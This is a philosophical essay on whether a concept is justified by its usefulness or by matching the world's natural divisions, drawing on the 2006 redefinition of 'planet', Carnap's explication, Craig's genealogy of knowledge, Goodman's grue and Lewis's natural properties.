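# Concepts as tools: whether usefulness justifies a concept, and what follows for reference and conceptual change

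## What it means to justify a concept

A concept is a way of classifying things that a thinker uses to recognise them, draw inferences about them and act on them. Someone with the concept *planet* can tell Jupiter from the stars around it and can infer that it orbits the Sun. Philosophers have long judged beliefs by whether they are true or whether the believer has sufficient evidence for them. Neither standard applies directly to a concept. The belief that Pluto is a planet is true or false, but the concept *planet*, as one component of that belief, is neither. Scientists nonetheless revise their concepts and claim to have improved them, which raises the question of what makes one concept better than another.

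Philosophers now use the term "conceptual engineering" for deliberately assessing and revising concepts. Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020) was the first volume on the subject. Its introduction distinguishes attempts to change the concepts people use from the normative question of which concepts they should use, and why. The normative question comes first, because sensibly replacing a concept requires some idea of what would make the replacement better.

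### The 2006 decision on "planet"

The International Astronomical Union (IAU) gave "planet" its first formal scientific definition in August 2006. Howells (2026), in *How do you define a planet?*, traces the different collections of objects the word had covered before then. Ancient Greek astronomers counted Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn, the Sun and the Moon, but not the Earth, which they took to be stationary. After Copernicus, planets were the bodies that orbit the Sun, including the Earth. Astronomers added Ceres in 1801 and several of its neighbours later, then reclassified them all as asteroids. They added Pluto in 1930. Metzger, Grundy and colleagues (2021), in *Moons Are Planets*, dispute part of this familiar history. On their reading of the literature, Copernican astronomers counted moons as planets too, and their successors taught this until the 1920s.

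Pluto's classification became awkward after astronomers began to observe other icy bodies in the Kuiper Belt, the region beyond Neptune, in 1992. In 2005 a team announced the discovery of Eris, a distant body about as large as Pluto. The IAU had different naming conventions for planets and minor bodies, and according to Metzger and colleagues, its leaders concluded that they had to decide which Eris was before they could name it.

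On 16 August 2006 the IAU (2006) published a draft definition that would have given the solar system twelve planets, with Pluto and Ceres among them. Eight days later the members at its assembly in Prague adopted a narrower one. According to the text that the IAU (2006) released after the vote, a planet is a celestial body that

- (a) orbits the Sun,
- (b) has enough mass for its own gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and
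- (c) has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit.

Eight bodies qualify as planets, from Mercury to Neptune. A body that meets (a) and (b) but not (c), and is not a satellite, is a "dwarf planet"; Pluto, Ceres and Eris were the first members of that class. The definition passed by a large majority, but the votes were not counted. A separate resolution, which made Pluto the prototype of a new category of distant objects, passed by 237 votes to 157, with 17 abstentions.

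Whether Pluto meets these criteria is a separate question from whether astronomers should classify by them. Observation answers the first question. Pluto orbits the Sun and is round, but it shares its region with many similar bodies, so it fails (c). The word "cleared" is somewhat vague. NDTV's *Why Pluto Lost Planet Status As NASA Chief Urges Reconsideration* reports that critics of the ruling point to the asteroids that share orbital space with Earth and Jupiter. Astronomers who apply the criterion therefore have to set a threshold, and can then measure whether a body meets it.

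Measurements of that kind can't show whether astronomers should classify by the criteria at all. In *Pluto and the Platypus*, the philosopher Slater quotes Alan Stern, who leads the New Horizons mission to Pluto, as objecting that astronomers classify objects by their properties and not by what they are near. Metzger and colleagues, including Stern, prefer a concept based on geological complexity, under which Pluto and many moons are planets. The dispute continues. In 2026 NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, told a Senate committee that he is "very much in the camp of make Pluto a planet again". New Horizons' 2015 images revealed mountains and nitrogen-ice glaciers on Pluto, but they didn't change the fact that Pluto fails to meet (c). They bear on its status only for someone who already thinks that geology should count.

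### Extension, reference, inferential role and ontology

The *extension* of a concept is the set of things it applies to. The IAU's concept has eight things in its extension, and the draft concept would have had twelve. Two different concepts can share an extension. The eight heaviest bodies that orbit the Sun directly happen to be the IAU's eight planets, but "one of the eight heaviest bodies that orbit the Sun directly" is a different concept. If astronomers found another body, heavier than Mercury, that had cleared its orbit, the IAU's concept would apply to nine bodies, while the other would still apply to eight and no longer include Mercury.

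*Reference* is the relation between a word or concept and what it is about. The name "Pluto" refers to a particular body. "Planet" refers to a kind, whose members make up the word's extension. Theories of reference differ over what establishes this relation, but finding something that roughly fits one's expectations is not enough. Percival Lowell used "Planet X" for a body whose gravity would explain irregularities he thought he saw in the orbits of Uranus and Neptune. Clyde Tombaugh, searching for that body, found Pluto near the position Lowell had predicted. But Pluto is far too small to have caused the supposed irregularities, which were within the observational error of the time. Tombaugh, as Slater remarks, did not find what he was looking for, and on the natural reading, "Planet X" referred to nothing.

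The *inferential role* of a concept consists of the inferences and explanations in which its users employ it. A Greek astronomer who learned that something was a planet could infer that it would move against the background of the stars. An astronomer who follows the IAU definition can infer that it is round and that it dominates its region. Someone who uses the geological concept can infer something about the body's structure, but nothing about what it orbits. Differences this large suggest that one word may express several concepts. Brusse argues in *Planets, pluralism, and conceptual lineage* that "planet" concealed two or more distinct concepts, each with its own scientific use.

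In *Conceptual Evaluation*, Pérez Carballo quotes a proposal by the philosopher of biology Ingo Brigandt that the content of a scientific concept includes the goal scientists pursue in using it, as well as its reference and inferential role. A concept's *function* is what having and using it does for its users, given their needs or aims. This definition leaves open whether goals are part of a concept's content.

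An agent's *ontology* is the set of kinds of things and states it uses to model its world. In 1930, astronomers' ontology included planets, comets, asteroids, moons and stars, but not Kuiper Belt objects. An announcement from Lowell Observatory described Tombaugh's discovery, Pluto, as neither a comet nor an asteroid. Slater sees this as reasoning by elimination: if it was none of the other familiar things, it had to be a planet. He thinks the lack of another category also helps explain why Pluto remained classified as a planet for so long while evidence of its oddity mounted.

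### Why evidence does not settle which concepts to use

Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet can agree about its mass, its orbit and its neighbours. Slater points out that the discoveries behind the 2006 vote were about the objects around Pluto and revealed nothing new about Pluto itself. They left astronomers to choose between fewer planets than people had thought and far more. Gibor Basri and Michael Brown, two astronomers involved in the debate, had argued that astronomers must give up either tradition or logical consistency. Slater replies that astronomers can consistently keep Pluto as a planet if they accept perhaps a few thousand more.

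Evidence counts for or against statements, and nobody can make a statement without already using some concepts. "Pluto is a planet in the IAU's sense" and "Pluto is a planet in the geological sense" are different statements, so an astronomer can reject the first and accept the second on the same evidence without contradiction. The astronomer still has to choose which of the two concepts to use in framing a hypothesis or writing a textbook.

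Queloz (2022) distinguishes reasons for belief and reasons for action from what he calls reasons for concept use, which are reasons to think in certain terms at all. Asking whether a cleared orbit matters on a particular occasion takes the concept for granted, whereas asking for a reason for concept use means asking why anyone should sort bodies by whether they have cleared their orbits. In his later book, *The Ethics of Conceptualization*, Queloz adds that such reasons bear on which concepts to adopt, keep or abandon, and thereby support or undermine the ordinary reasons for belief and action that people state in those concepts.

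Evidence still matters to the choice. If astronomers had found nothing but Pluto beyond Neptune, few people would have seen a reason to reopen the question. But evidence bears on the choice of a concept only through some standard for good classification, and that standard is not itself an astronomical finding. Slater suggests the standard "avoid lonely categories", meaning that we should not create a class for a single odd object. This would help explain why astronomers first grouped Pluto with the planets and why a new class became attractive once they knew of its neighbours. He defends the standard by arguing that classifications carry information, and that a scheme with as many classes as objects would carry very little. Other standards can override it, and it allows more than one answer about Pluto.

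Slater therefore denies both that astronomers discovered that Pluto is not a planet and that they merely laid down an arbitrary convention. He allows that discovery and choice may differ only in degree, since even an ordinary discovery rests on accepted norms for interpreting data. That seems right, but checking Pluto against a criterion is still different from deciding whether to have the criterion.

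### Explaining, justifying and fixing reference

When people call a concept useful, they may mean that its usefulness explains why we have it, justifies keeping it, or determines what it refers to. The claim about explanation requires historical or psychological evidence. The claim about justification requires comparing the concept with alternatives and judging which goals are worth serving. The claim about reference requires a theory of what gives words and mental states their content, which philosophers call a metasemantics. One can accept any of the three claims while rejecting the other two.

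*Explaining.* Metzger and colleagues try to discredit the concept behind the IAU's definition by explaining its origin. By their account, the public of the early 1800s had only just accepted that the Earth goes round the Sun, and wanted to keep parts of the older cosmology, including its purposeful order and the assumptions of astrology. A concept that limited the planets to a small, orderly set and excluded the moons let them do so. Astronomers, who had largely lost interest in planets between about 1910 and 1955, then adopted the popular concept without much thought. If this history is correct, what the concept did for its early users explains why it exists but gives astronomers today no reason to keep it. A reader may doubt the history, which conflicts with the one astronomers usually tell, but explaining a concept would still be different from justifying it. Slater draws the same contrast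 in describing the astronomer Stuart Ross Taylor's view that tradition and sentiment explained why Pluto was counted as a planet for so long but did not justify counting it as one.

Even if Metzger and colleagues are right about the origin of the IAU's concept of a planet, an astronomer could still defend the concept by what it does now. David Jewitt, quoted by Slater, argued that grouping Pluto with the Kuiper Belt objects makes sense for understanding where Pluto came from, because the same processes shaped its orbit and theirs. A defender of the IAU could borrow that argument. The benefit is to present-day research on orbits, so it cannot explain why the concept attracted the public two centuries ago. The benefit also doesn't have to determine what the concept refers to. The IAU's concept applies to its eight bodies because they meet three written criteria, and they would still meet those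 criteria if the concept proved useless for every purpose.

*Fixing reference.* Someone might hold that a concept refers to whatever it must pick out to do its job. Suppose the job of the Greek concept of a planet was to keep track of the lights that move against the stars. On this theory, the concept referred to those seven lights, including the Sun and the Moon, because its users needed to track them. Someone who accepts this can still think that modern astronomers have no reason to keep the Greek concept. They can also deny that the job explains the concept's origin, since the Greeks might have inherited the grouping for some unrelated reason and put it to this use later.

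### Two views of what justifies a concept

According to the *usefulness view*, a concept, like a tool, is justified by how well it serves its users' goals. This idea has roots in the work of Rudolf Carnap, who treated the choice of a language as a practical decision.

On the *joint-carving view*, a concept is better the more closely it matches objective divisions in the world, which do not depend on what anyone wants from a classification. Pérez Carballo, who argues against this view, says it is perhaps the orthodox one among philosophers.

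People who hold the two views could agree about which concepts are good but disagree about why. Someone who holds the joint-carving view can accept that the best definition of "planet" will also be the most useful to astronomers, and say it is useful because it fits real divisions among celestial bodies. Those who hold the usefulness view can accept that good concepts often follow such divisions, and reply that following them matters because astronomers want to explain and predict. The astronomers' own arguments are hard to assign to either view. Metzger and colleagues recommend the geological concept both as the most useful one for science and as one that aligns with a deep explanation of how life arose in the cosmos. Brown, defending the IAU, wrote that Pluto is part of a vast population and belongs with it. This sounds like a claim about the world's own divisions, but one could restate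 it as a claim about what helps astronomers understand Pluto.

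## The case that concepts are tools

### Lewis on classification and experience

Astronomers might find the IAU's concept of a planet useless, but nothing they observe could show it to be false. In *A Pragmatic Conception of the A Priori*, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis (1923) held that the same is true of classifications in general. He argued that we have to accept what we observe, whereas we lay down definitions ourselves and could have laid them down differently. He was rejecting a common earlier account of a priori truths, those that don't depend on experience, which held that the mind cannot help accepting them. If experience had been different, he wrote, a definition and the classification it embodies might be "inconvenient, fantastic, or useless", but could not be false.

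Lewis also argued that classification has to come before investigation, using an example from Einstein. Lightning strikes a railway track at two places, A and B, and we want to know whether the strikes were simultaneous. Einstein proposes to put an observer halfway between them, with mirrors that show both places, and to call the strikes simultaneous if the observer sees both flashes together. This assumes that light takes as long to arrive from A as from B. Checking that assumption would require timing the light at separate places, which already requires a test of simultaneity. Einstein therefore treats the equal travel times as a stipulation, and until physicists have made some such stipulation, no observation can show whether the strikes were simultaneous.

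A stipulation can still fail. Suppose that event A passed the test for simultaneity with event B, and B passed it with event C, but A did not pass it with C. Lewis thought physicists would certainly drop the definition because it would not simplify their account of events. Dropping it would not show that it was false, since A and B would still satisfy it.

His other example is the principle that nobody can photograph a spirit. If carefully controlled photographs of spirits became common, people might redefine "spirit", redefine "matter" or revise their supposed laws of nature. Lewis regarded these as parts of a single problem. The photographs would not require any particular solution, and someone sufficiently attached to the old categories could keep them and accept the mystery. In the same way, a physicist committed to absolute space and time could always blame an experimental error or an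 undiscovered law. The only objection would be that other concepts bring more of the observations into order. Stump (2017), in *The pragmatic theory of the a priori*, finds problems in Lewis's use of Einstein but thinks that correcting them leaves the basic idea intact.

This argument establishes less than the usefulness view claims, because even if a classification can't be false, some standard other than usefulness might apply to it. Lewis said that most early scientific definitions failed because they matched "no natural cleavage" and did not correlate with any important uniformity in how things behave. Someone who holds the joint-carving view could agree. But Lewis valued natural cleavages because they let people use one observed feature as a clue to others. He also held that we can choose how to sort the facts but can't choose the facts themselves. In 1929 he named this position "conceptualistic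 pragmatism". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Clarence Irving Lewis (1883—1964)*, it holds that an agent's concepts come from social heritage and cognitive interests, and that the choice among alternatives is pragmatic.

William James had tied classification to interests a generation earlier. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) he argued that the essence of a thing is whichever of its properties matters most for someone's purposes. A sheet of paper is a writing surface to someone writing a letter and fuel to someone who needs a fire. Klein, in *Was James Psychologistic?*, finds in James's more technical work a form of conventionalism about the a priori, which James reached by thinking about the evolution of cognition. John Dewey explicitly compared conceptions and theories to tools in *Reconstruction in Philosophy* (1920), where he wrote that their value lies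 in their capacity to work, as the results of using them show. James and Dewey both applied this idea to truth as well, but the usefulness view doesn't require that. Someone can choose the concept *planet* for its usefulness and still hold that "Pluto is round" is true because of Pluto's shape.

### Carnap's linguistic frameworks

Rudolf Carnap belonged to the Vienna Circle, which wanted philosophy to meet the standards of the exact sciences. In *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology*, Carnap (1950) addressed philosophers who needed to talk about numbers and properties but were uneasy about whether such things exist. He argued that to speak about a new kind of thing, people have to construct a *linguistic framework*. They introduce a general term for the kind, such as "number", and variables that range over its members, so that they can say "there is a number such that...". They also need rules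 for using and testing these statements.

*Internal questions* arise once people have accepted a framework. Someone can find out whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk by looking, and whether there is a prime number greater than a hundred by working it out. *External questions* are about the reality of the whole system of things or numbers. The internal question "Are there numbers?" has a trivial answer, because five is a number, so philosophers who argue about it at length must mean something else. Carnap could think of no evidence that both sides would accept as relevant, so he concluded that they had mistaken a practical question, whether to adopt the number language, for a theoretical one.

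Carnap thought that facts were relevant to such decisions. Someone who asks whether there really are space-time points might want to know whether our experience makes it expedient and fruitful to describe the world with them. He counted this as an ordinary empirical question whose answer is a matter of degree. Facts may matter more in some decisions than in others. Every measurement yields a rational number, which can be written as a fraction, so physicists could restrict their coordinates to rational numbers without contradicting any experiment. But they would have to give up ordinary geometry, in which the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has the irrational length √2. They use the real numbers because they make the mathematics simpler. Observation has more to do with their use of three spatial dimensions. Carnap thought that if investigators confirmed beyond reasonable doubt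 that a ball had moved out of a sealed box at a séance, it might be advisable to use four.

Carnap insisted that the efficiency of a language is a reason to accept it, not evidence that the things it describes are real. Many readers will ask why talk of physical objects works so well if not because there are physical objects. He answered that to be real, in the scientific sense, is to have a place within the system of things, so nobody can meaningfully ask whether the system itself is real. This answer will satisfy only those who already accept his account of reality.

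He recommended being "tolerant in permitting linguistic forms" and letting specialists use whatever forms seem useful to them, because he expected further work to eliminate the useless ones sooner or later. He offered little support for that prediction. If Metzger and colleagues are right about the popular concept of a planet, a concept can last for a century for reasons that have little to do with its scientific value.

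Interpreters disagree about how large a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that a framework is a natural language, so asking an internal question is just asking a question in, say, English. Carnap's examples fit this awkwardly, since he describes adding the framework of integers to a language that already has the natural numbers.

### Explication and the concept of a fish

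Carnap also had a method for improving concepts one at a time, which he called *explication* and described most fully in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). The theorist replaces an inexact concept, the *explicandum*, with a more exact one, the *explicatum*, for some theoretical purpose. Brun's *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering* (2015) divides the work into two phases. The theorist first clarifies which use of the old word is at issue, with examples of what it does and doesn't apply to, and then states rules for using the new concept.

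Carnap's example was the everyday concept of a fish, which once covered whales. Zoologists replaced it with a concept that he called *piscis*. Brun defines this, for simplicity, as a cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate, which leaves whales out. Carnap judged an explicatum by four criteria:

- *Similarity.* People can use the new concept in most cases where they used the old one. A cod is both a fish and a piscis.
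- *Exactness.* Explicit rules connect the new concept to a system of scientific concepts, here including *vertebrate* and *cold-blooded*.
- *Fruitfulness.* The new concept helps scientists to state many general laws. Whales breathe air and suckle their young, so a zoologist who counted them as fish would have to allow for them in any generalisation about how fish breathe or reproduce.
- *Simplicity.* If two candidates do well enough on the other criteria, the theorist should prefer the one with simpler rules and simpler laws.

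Each criterion is a matter of degree. Carnap required so little similarity between the old concept and the new one that he could say *fish* and *piscis* "do not even approximately coincide". Brun points out that the everyday concept is perfectly appropriate for fishmongers. Zoologists replaced it because it served their different purpose poorly, not because they had found a mistake in it.

Sometimes one word needs more than one replacement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology*, a supplement to its entry on Carnap, describes his work on "confirmation". When scientists say that evidence *E* confirms a hypothesis *H*, they may mean that *H* is probable given *E*:

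P(*H* | *E*) > *t*, for some threshold *t*.

Or they may mean that *E* makes *H* more probable than it was before:

P(*H* | *E*) > P(*H*).

If a medical test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1% to 10%, and the threshold is 50%, the result confirms the diagnosis in the second sense but not in the first. In 1945 Carl Hempel showed that several plausible assumptions about confirmation together imply that every statement confirms every other. Carnap's distinction removes the paradox, because some of the assumptions concern the first sense and others the second. Carnap had confused the two in parts of his book's first edition. The usefulness view seems to have no better example than this one, because philosophers made progress by separating the two concepts, without having to decide which of them confirmation really is.

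Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict, because a new concept makes new discoveries possible by differing from the old one. They conclude that explication is inherently paradoxical. "Paradoxical" may be too strong, since nobody has to maximise both, and designers of ordinary tools routinely make such trade-offs. But Carnap gave no rule for making the trade-off beyond looking to the purpose at hand. Peter Strawson thought that a philosopher who replaces a puzzling concept has only changed the subject.

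Carnap's account of fruitfulness also suits only certain purposes. A court or hospital may need a concept that helps it treat people fairly or quickly, whether or not it appears in any laws of nature. Brun therefore treats explication as the form of conceptual re-engineering that serves theory, and expects other forms to need other criteria.

### Quine's objection

Carnap's position depends on the claim that people don't assert anything by adopting a framework. To defend it, he has to separate the rules that give words their meaning from the claims that people make with those words. W. V. Quine objected, as Carnap reported in a footnote, that there is no sharp line between questions of meaning and questions of fact, or between accepting a language and accepting an assertion made in it. When physicists gave up absolute simultaneity, for instance, they changed both how they used the word "simultaneous"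 and what they believed about space and time. On Quine's view, there may be no answer to which changes were changes of meaning and which were changes of belief.

Lewis had already conceded part of this. He thought the concepts involved in relativity differ only in degree from the laws of logic, and that people may revise definitions and laws of nature together. But he still distinguished principles that people can maintain whatever happens from generalisations that experience might prove "flatly false".

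If Quine is right, Carnap can no longer dismiss external questions as having no factual content. Adopting the number language may include accepting that there are numbers, and a philosopher can then reasonably ask whether that is true. The usefulness view does not need Carnap's dismissal, though. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), Quine wanted more pragmatism than Carnap and Lewis did, and complained that they were pragmatic about the choice of a language but not about beliefs stated within it. Carnap's footnote also records that he and Quine agreed that a language should be chosen with what Quine called "tolerance and an experimental spirit".

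Quine's objection threatens the idea that we should judge concepts by their usefulness and beliefs by the evidence. But a difference of degree may be enough to preserve this distinction, since a new measurement of Pluto bears directly on beliefs about its size and only indirectly on the criteria for being a planet.

Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that Quine's criticisms leave Carnap's central points untouched. Stump defends Lewis more cautiously. He grants that the strictly logical role Lewis gave to a priori principles may be vulnerable to objections like Quine's, but argues that the principles also have an epistemological role that these objections don't undermine. The railway example makes this plausible, because physicists need some test of simultaneity before they can time anything at a distance, even if they later replace the test.

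### Craig on why people need a concept of knowledge

Carnap's zoologists knew what they wanted a concept for, but nobody designed the concept of knowledge. Philosophers had mostly tried to analyse it by listing conditions individually necessary and jointly sufficient for knowing something. Edward Craig (1990), in *Knowledge and the State of Nature*, instead began with a hypothesis about what the concept does for people and tried to build the concept from that. Philosophers call this a *genealogy*. Kusch and McKenna (2018), in *The genealogical method in epistemology*, present it as a two-stage model.

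The model starts with a small community whose members cooperate, talk face to face and differ in their skills. They cannot find out everything for themselves, so they depend on one another's testimony. Someone who wants to know whether a tiger is approaching the village has to pick out a person worth asking. Craig supposes that the community has a simple concept for this purpose, that of a *protoknower*. A typical protoknower on some question

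- is as likely to be right about it as the inquirer's present needs require,
- is honest,
- can get the inquirer to believe the answer,
- is accessible to the inquirer here and now,
- speaks in a way that the inquirer can understand, and
- has some feature by which the inquirer can recognise a good informant.

If the question is about tigers, being at the top of a tree could be such a feature. Craig does not offer the list as a definition, because people can still use the concept when some items are missing.

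In the second stage, people would turn this concept into something like ours, a process Craig calls *objectivisation*. They start to ask whether they are themselves protoknowers. They also recommend informants to one another, and a recommended informant has to be good enough for whoever receives the recommendation as well as whoever gives it. As recommendations reach more people with different needs, the standard rises until an informant has to be reliable enough for even a very demanding inquirer. Meanwhile, a recommendation becomes a sufficient sign of a good informant. When people act in groups, each is content if somebody in the group can get the information, so the concept becomes less closely tied to any particular act of asking.

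Craig can use this to explain features of knowledge that have troubled other theories. Suppose someone reads the correct time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. The belief is true, and the person has a reason for it, but most philosophers deny that it is knowledge. On Craig's account, a demanding inquirer would not want an informant who is right by luck. The model also predicts that standards for knowledge will vary with context. Kusch and McKenna explain that Craig thinks rival theories, which stress reliable methods, causal connections or good reasons, are each partly right and conflict only when philosophers over-generalise them.

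A fit of this kind is some evidence for the model, but Craig knew what he had to explain when he built it. Kusch and McKenna themselves describe the results as "retrodictions". Craig did not mean the two stages as prehistory. He later wrote that the circumstances that favour forming the concept still exist, and that without them he would have no support for his claim about the concept's core. Kusch and McKenna doubt that there is a core. They point out that *Homo sapiens* developed out of *Homo erectus*, but nobody thinks that *Homo erectus* is the essence of *Homo sapiens*.

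Other philosophers suggest that the concept of knowledge has a different function, such as signalling that inquiry can stop, giving an assurance, or separating people who deserve blame from people who don't. Mikkel Gerken gives the example of a friend who remarks that Galileo knew in 1616 that the Earth orbits the Sun, when nobody in the conversation needs Galileo as an informant. Kusch and McKenna reply by distinguishing a tool's designated functions from its accidental ones. People can stir a drink with a screwdriver because of its shape, but it has that shape for turning screws. Kusch and McKenna also allow that the concept of knowledge may be like a Swiss Army knife, with several designated functions and none more basic than the others. Michael Williams raises a different worry, that people in Craig's imagined community could get the information they need without any word for knowledge.

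If we set that worry aside, the genealogy gives nearly everyone a reason to have some concept of this kind, because nearly everyone depends on other people for information. Since we still have this need, the genealogy does more than explain why we have the concept. But it doesn't show that the demanding concept at the end of the process meets the need better than other concepts would, such as a looser one. Critics can also still ask which needs give a concept authority over us, a question that Queloz has made central.

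### Thomasson on disputes in metaphysics

Amie Thomasson combines Carnap's distinction with an interest in what concepts are for. In *Ontology Made Easy* (2015) she argues that competent speakers can settle many questions of existence by drawing inferences from undisputed statements. For example, if there are five books on the table, then the number of books is five, so there is a number. If these questions are this easy to answer, it is puzzling that metaphysicians have argued about them for so long.

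Part of her explanation uses David Plunkett and Tim Sundell's idea of *metalinguistic negotiation*, in which people who seem to disagree about a thing are pressing rival views about how to use a word, and do so by using that word. For example, people arguing about whether Secretariat, a champion racehorse, was an athlete can agree on every race the horse ran and still disagree about whether "athlete" should cover horses. They may care a good deal, because calling someone an athlete confers a kind of honour. Astronomers were in much the same position when they agreed about Pluto's mass and orbit but disputed whether it is a planet.

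In *Metaphysical Disputes and Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2017), Thomasson proposes that many disputes in metaphysics are of this sort. Two philosophers who disagree about whether a person could survive the loss of all their memories may agree about everything that would happen to the body and the brain. On her reading, they still have to settle which concept of a person to use, and this matters because people rely on the concept when they assign responsibility, keep promises and decide who inherits. Her account therefore differs from the familiar complaint that metaphysicians are only arguing about words.

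Most metaphysicians would deny that they are discussing words. Thomasson can reply that people often negotiate over a word without noticing, because they use the word rather than mention it. Her evidence is that the dispute continues after the parties have agreed on the other facts. That evidence isn't conclusive, since a metaphysician can say the parties still disagree about one fact, whether the person survives.

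In her chapter in Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's volume, she turns this diagnosis into a method. The philosopher works out what function a concept has served, asks whether we still want that function or would prefer another, and then considers which concept would serve the chosen function best. The method doesn't require first discovering what persons or works of art really are. Someone who holds the joint-carving view will reject that last claim, even if they agree that the two philosophers are arguing about which concept of a person to use.

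## The case that good concepts match the structure of the world

Thomasson's method starts from what people want a concept to do. But some concepts seem defective even when the people using them have ordinary aims and say nothing false. Most of the support for the joint-carving view comes from such examples, and the best known is in Nelson Goodman's *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955).

### Green and grue

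Pick a future date, say the start of the year 3000. In the version that Andrews (2023), in *Realism and the Value of Explanation*, uses, a thing is *grue* if

- someone observes it before that date and it is green, or
- nobody observes it before that date and it is blue.

An object doesn't have to change colour to be grue. A green emerald in a museum today is grue, and in 3001 it will still be green and grue. But an emerald that miners first dig up in 3001 is grue only if it is blue.

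Suppose that jewellers have examined a million emeralds and found them all green. They examined them all before 3000, so the emeralds were all grue as well. Now compare two hypotheses:

- *H*₁: all emeralds are green.
- *H*₂: all emeralds are grue.

They agree about every emerald that anyone has seen or will see before 3000. They disagree about the ones that turn up later, which will be green if *H*₁ is true and blue if *H*₂ is true. Let *E* be the evidence that the million emeralds were green. Given that people observed them before 3000, each hypothesis makes *E* certain, so P(*E* | *H*₁) = P(*E* | *H*₂) = 1. Bayes's theorem then gives

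P(*H*₁ | *E*) / P(*H*₂ | *E*) = P(*H*₁) / P(*H*₂).

Someone who thought *H*₁ a thousand times more probable than *H*₂ before seeing any emeralds should still think it exactly a thousand times more probable after seeing a million. The evidence rules out the hypothesis that all emeralds are red, but it doesn't favour green over grue.

Whether "grue" looks artificial depends on which words one starts with. To speakers who start with "green" and "blue", it looks artificial because its definition mentions a date. Goodman introduced a second word, *bleen*, which applies to a thing if it is observed before 3000 and is blue, or if it is not observed before 3000 and is green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green": a thing is green if it is observed before 3000 and is grue, or if it is not observed before 3000 and is bleen. Titelbaum argues in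 *Not Enough There There* that the problem affects any account of how people should draw conclusions from evidence, because evidence alone doesn't contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others.

A defender of the usefulness view can't cite past success to show that *green* serves our purposes better than *grue*, because the two concepts have the same record with emeralds. Anyone who ever predicted that the next emerald would be grue was right. Appealing to a difference in purposes doesn't help either. Suppose two jewellers in 2999 both need newly mined green stones for an order in 3001. One generalises with *green* and waits for new emeralds. The other generalises with *grue*, expects the new emeralds to be blue, and buys something else. If emeralds stay green, the second jeweller has failed by a standard that both share. Since their purposes are the same, those purposes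 can't explain why one concept served them and the other didn't, and the explanation seems to lie in the emeralds.

Goodman explained the difference between "green" and "grue" by our habits. People have often used "green" to generalise from observed cases to unobserved ones, and they have never used "grue" this way, so "green" is better *entrenched*. This is hard to accept as the full explanation, because even if our ancestors had talked about grue things, that would give us no reason to expect blue emeralds.

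The example rules out a crude form of the usefulness view, on which a concept's past success or its users' goals are enough to make it good. It doesn't rule out a more careful version, on which usefulness also depends on the world, just as how well a saw works depends on the wood as well as on what the carpenter wants. *Green*, for instance, may be useful because of how emeralds are. Defenders of the joint-carving view therefore have to show that fitting the world is good for some reason beyond usefulness.

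### David Lewis on natural properties

They also have to say what the difference between green and grue consists in. Most of them now start from the account David Lewis (not C. I. Lewis) gave in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), which distinguishes two conceptions of a property. On the *abundant* conception, any class of things is a property, including classes of merely possible things. Being green, being grue, and being golden or wooden are all properties, and so are a vast number that nobody could ever describe. Lewis wrote that abundant properties carve reality at the joints "and everywhere else as well". Any two things, whether perfect duplicates or nothing alike, share infinitely many of these properties and differ in infinitely many others, so counting shared properties is useless as a test of resemblance.

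Lewis proposed to add an elite minority, the *natural* properties. Things that share a natural property resemble each other, and what a thing can cause depends on its natural properties. The *perfectly* natural properties are roughly those needed to describe the world completely and without redundancy, and Lewis thought that physics is partly an attempt to list them. An electron's charge is a plausible candidate. Other properties are natural to some lesser degree. For example, there may be no single perfectly natural property of being metallic, but a group of closely related perfectly natural properties could make *metallic* fairly natural.

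The idea of a sparse set of properties came from David Armstrong, who believed in *universals*, entities wholly present in each of the things that have them. Lewis thought one could either accept universals or take it as a basic fact that some classes are natural and others aren't. He argued for drawing the distinction on the grounds that philosophers need it for many other purposes, such as saying what a duplicate is. A perfect copying machine would produce a page that matched the original in size, shape and chemistry, down to the arrangement of its quarks. The two pages would still differ in countless abundant properties, such as their location and perhaps their owner. Lewis could say that they are duplicates because they have the same perfectly natural properties. He also used the distinction in his accounts of laws of nature and causation, and to help explain what words refer to.

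That argument is respectable, but it supports the perfectly natural properties more than the concepts people usually argue about. Lewis doubted that there were universals even for the colours. *Planet*, *knowledge* and *person* are still further from fundamental physics, so the joint-carving view can rank them only if naturalness comes in degrees that someone can estimate. Philosophers also disagree about which properties are perfectly natural. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* notes that dualists about the mind may include consciousness and some moral realists may include goodness.

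An example in Wilhelm's *The Value of Naturalness* (2023) makes the middle of the scale look especially awkward. Weeds resemble one another in their social role, since people tend to pull them up. A weed's presence can cause a gardener to remove it, and the fact that a plant is a weed explains why shops don't sell it alongside the flowers. So being a weed has the features Lewis used to pick out natural properties, yet what makes something a weed is partly social. Wilhelm concludes that natural properties need not be fundamental. If that is right, we can't assume that natural divisions are always independent of what people want.

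### Sider on true beliefs in the wrong terms

Theodore Sider argues that people ought to think in terms of natural properties, which doesn't follow from the existence of such properties alone. The central example in his *Writing the Book of the World* (2011) is a universe completely full of fluid, red on one side of a vertical plane and blue on the other. The people who encounter it ignore that plane and divide the universe along a diagonal instead, calling everything to the left of it "bred" and everything to the right "rue". The regions they call bred really are bred, and they make no mistakes about where the red and blue regions are, because they have no beliefs about red and blue. Sider nonetheless thinks they have "got the wrong concepts" and are missing something about their world.

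He takes this to hold of belief in general. In his view, beliefs aim at truth in joint-carving terms just as basically as they aim at truth, whether or not the believer has any such goal in mind, and the value of achieving this isn't merely instrumental. He prefers a strong version of the thesis, on which it is worse to use concepts like *grue* at all. On a weaker version, only the beliefs people form with such concepts are open to criticism, so someone could use "grue" and "bleen" freely as long as what they said about emeralds amounted to the claim that emeralds are green.

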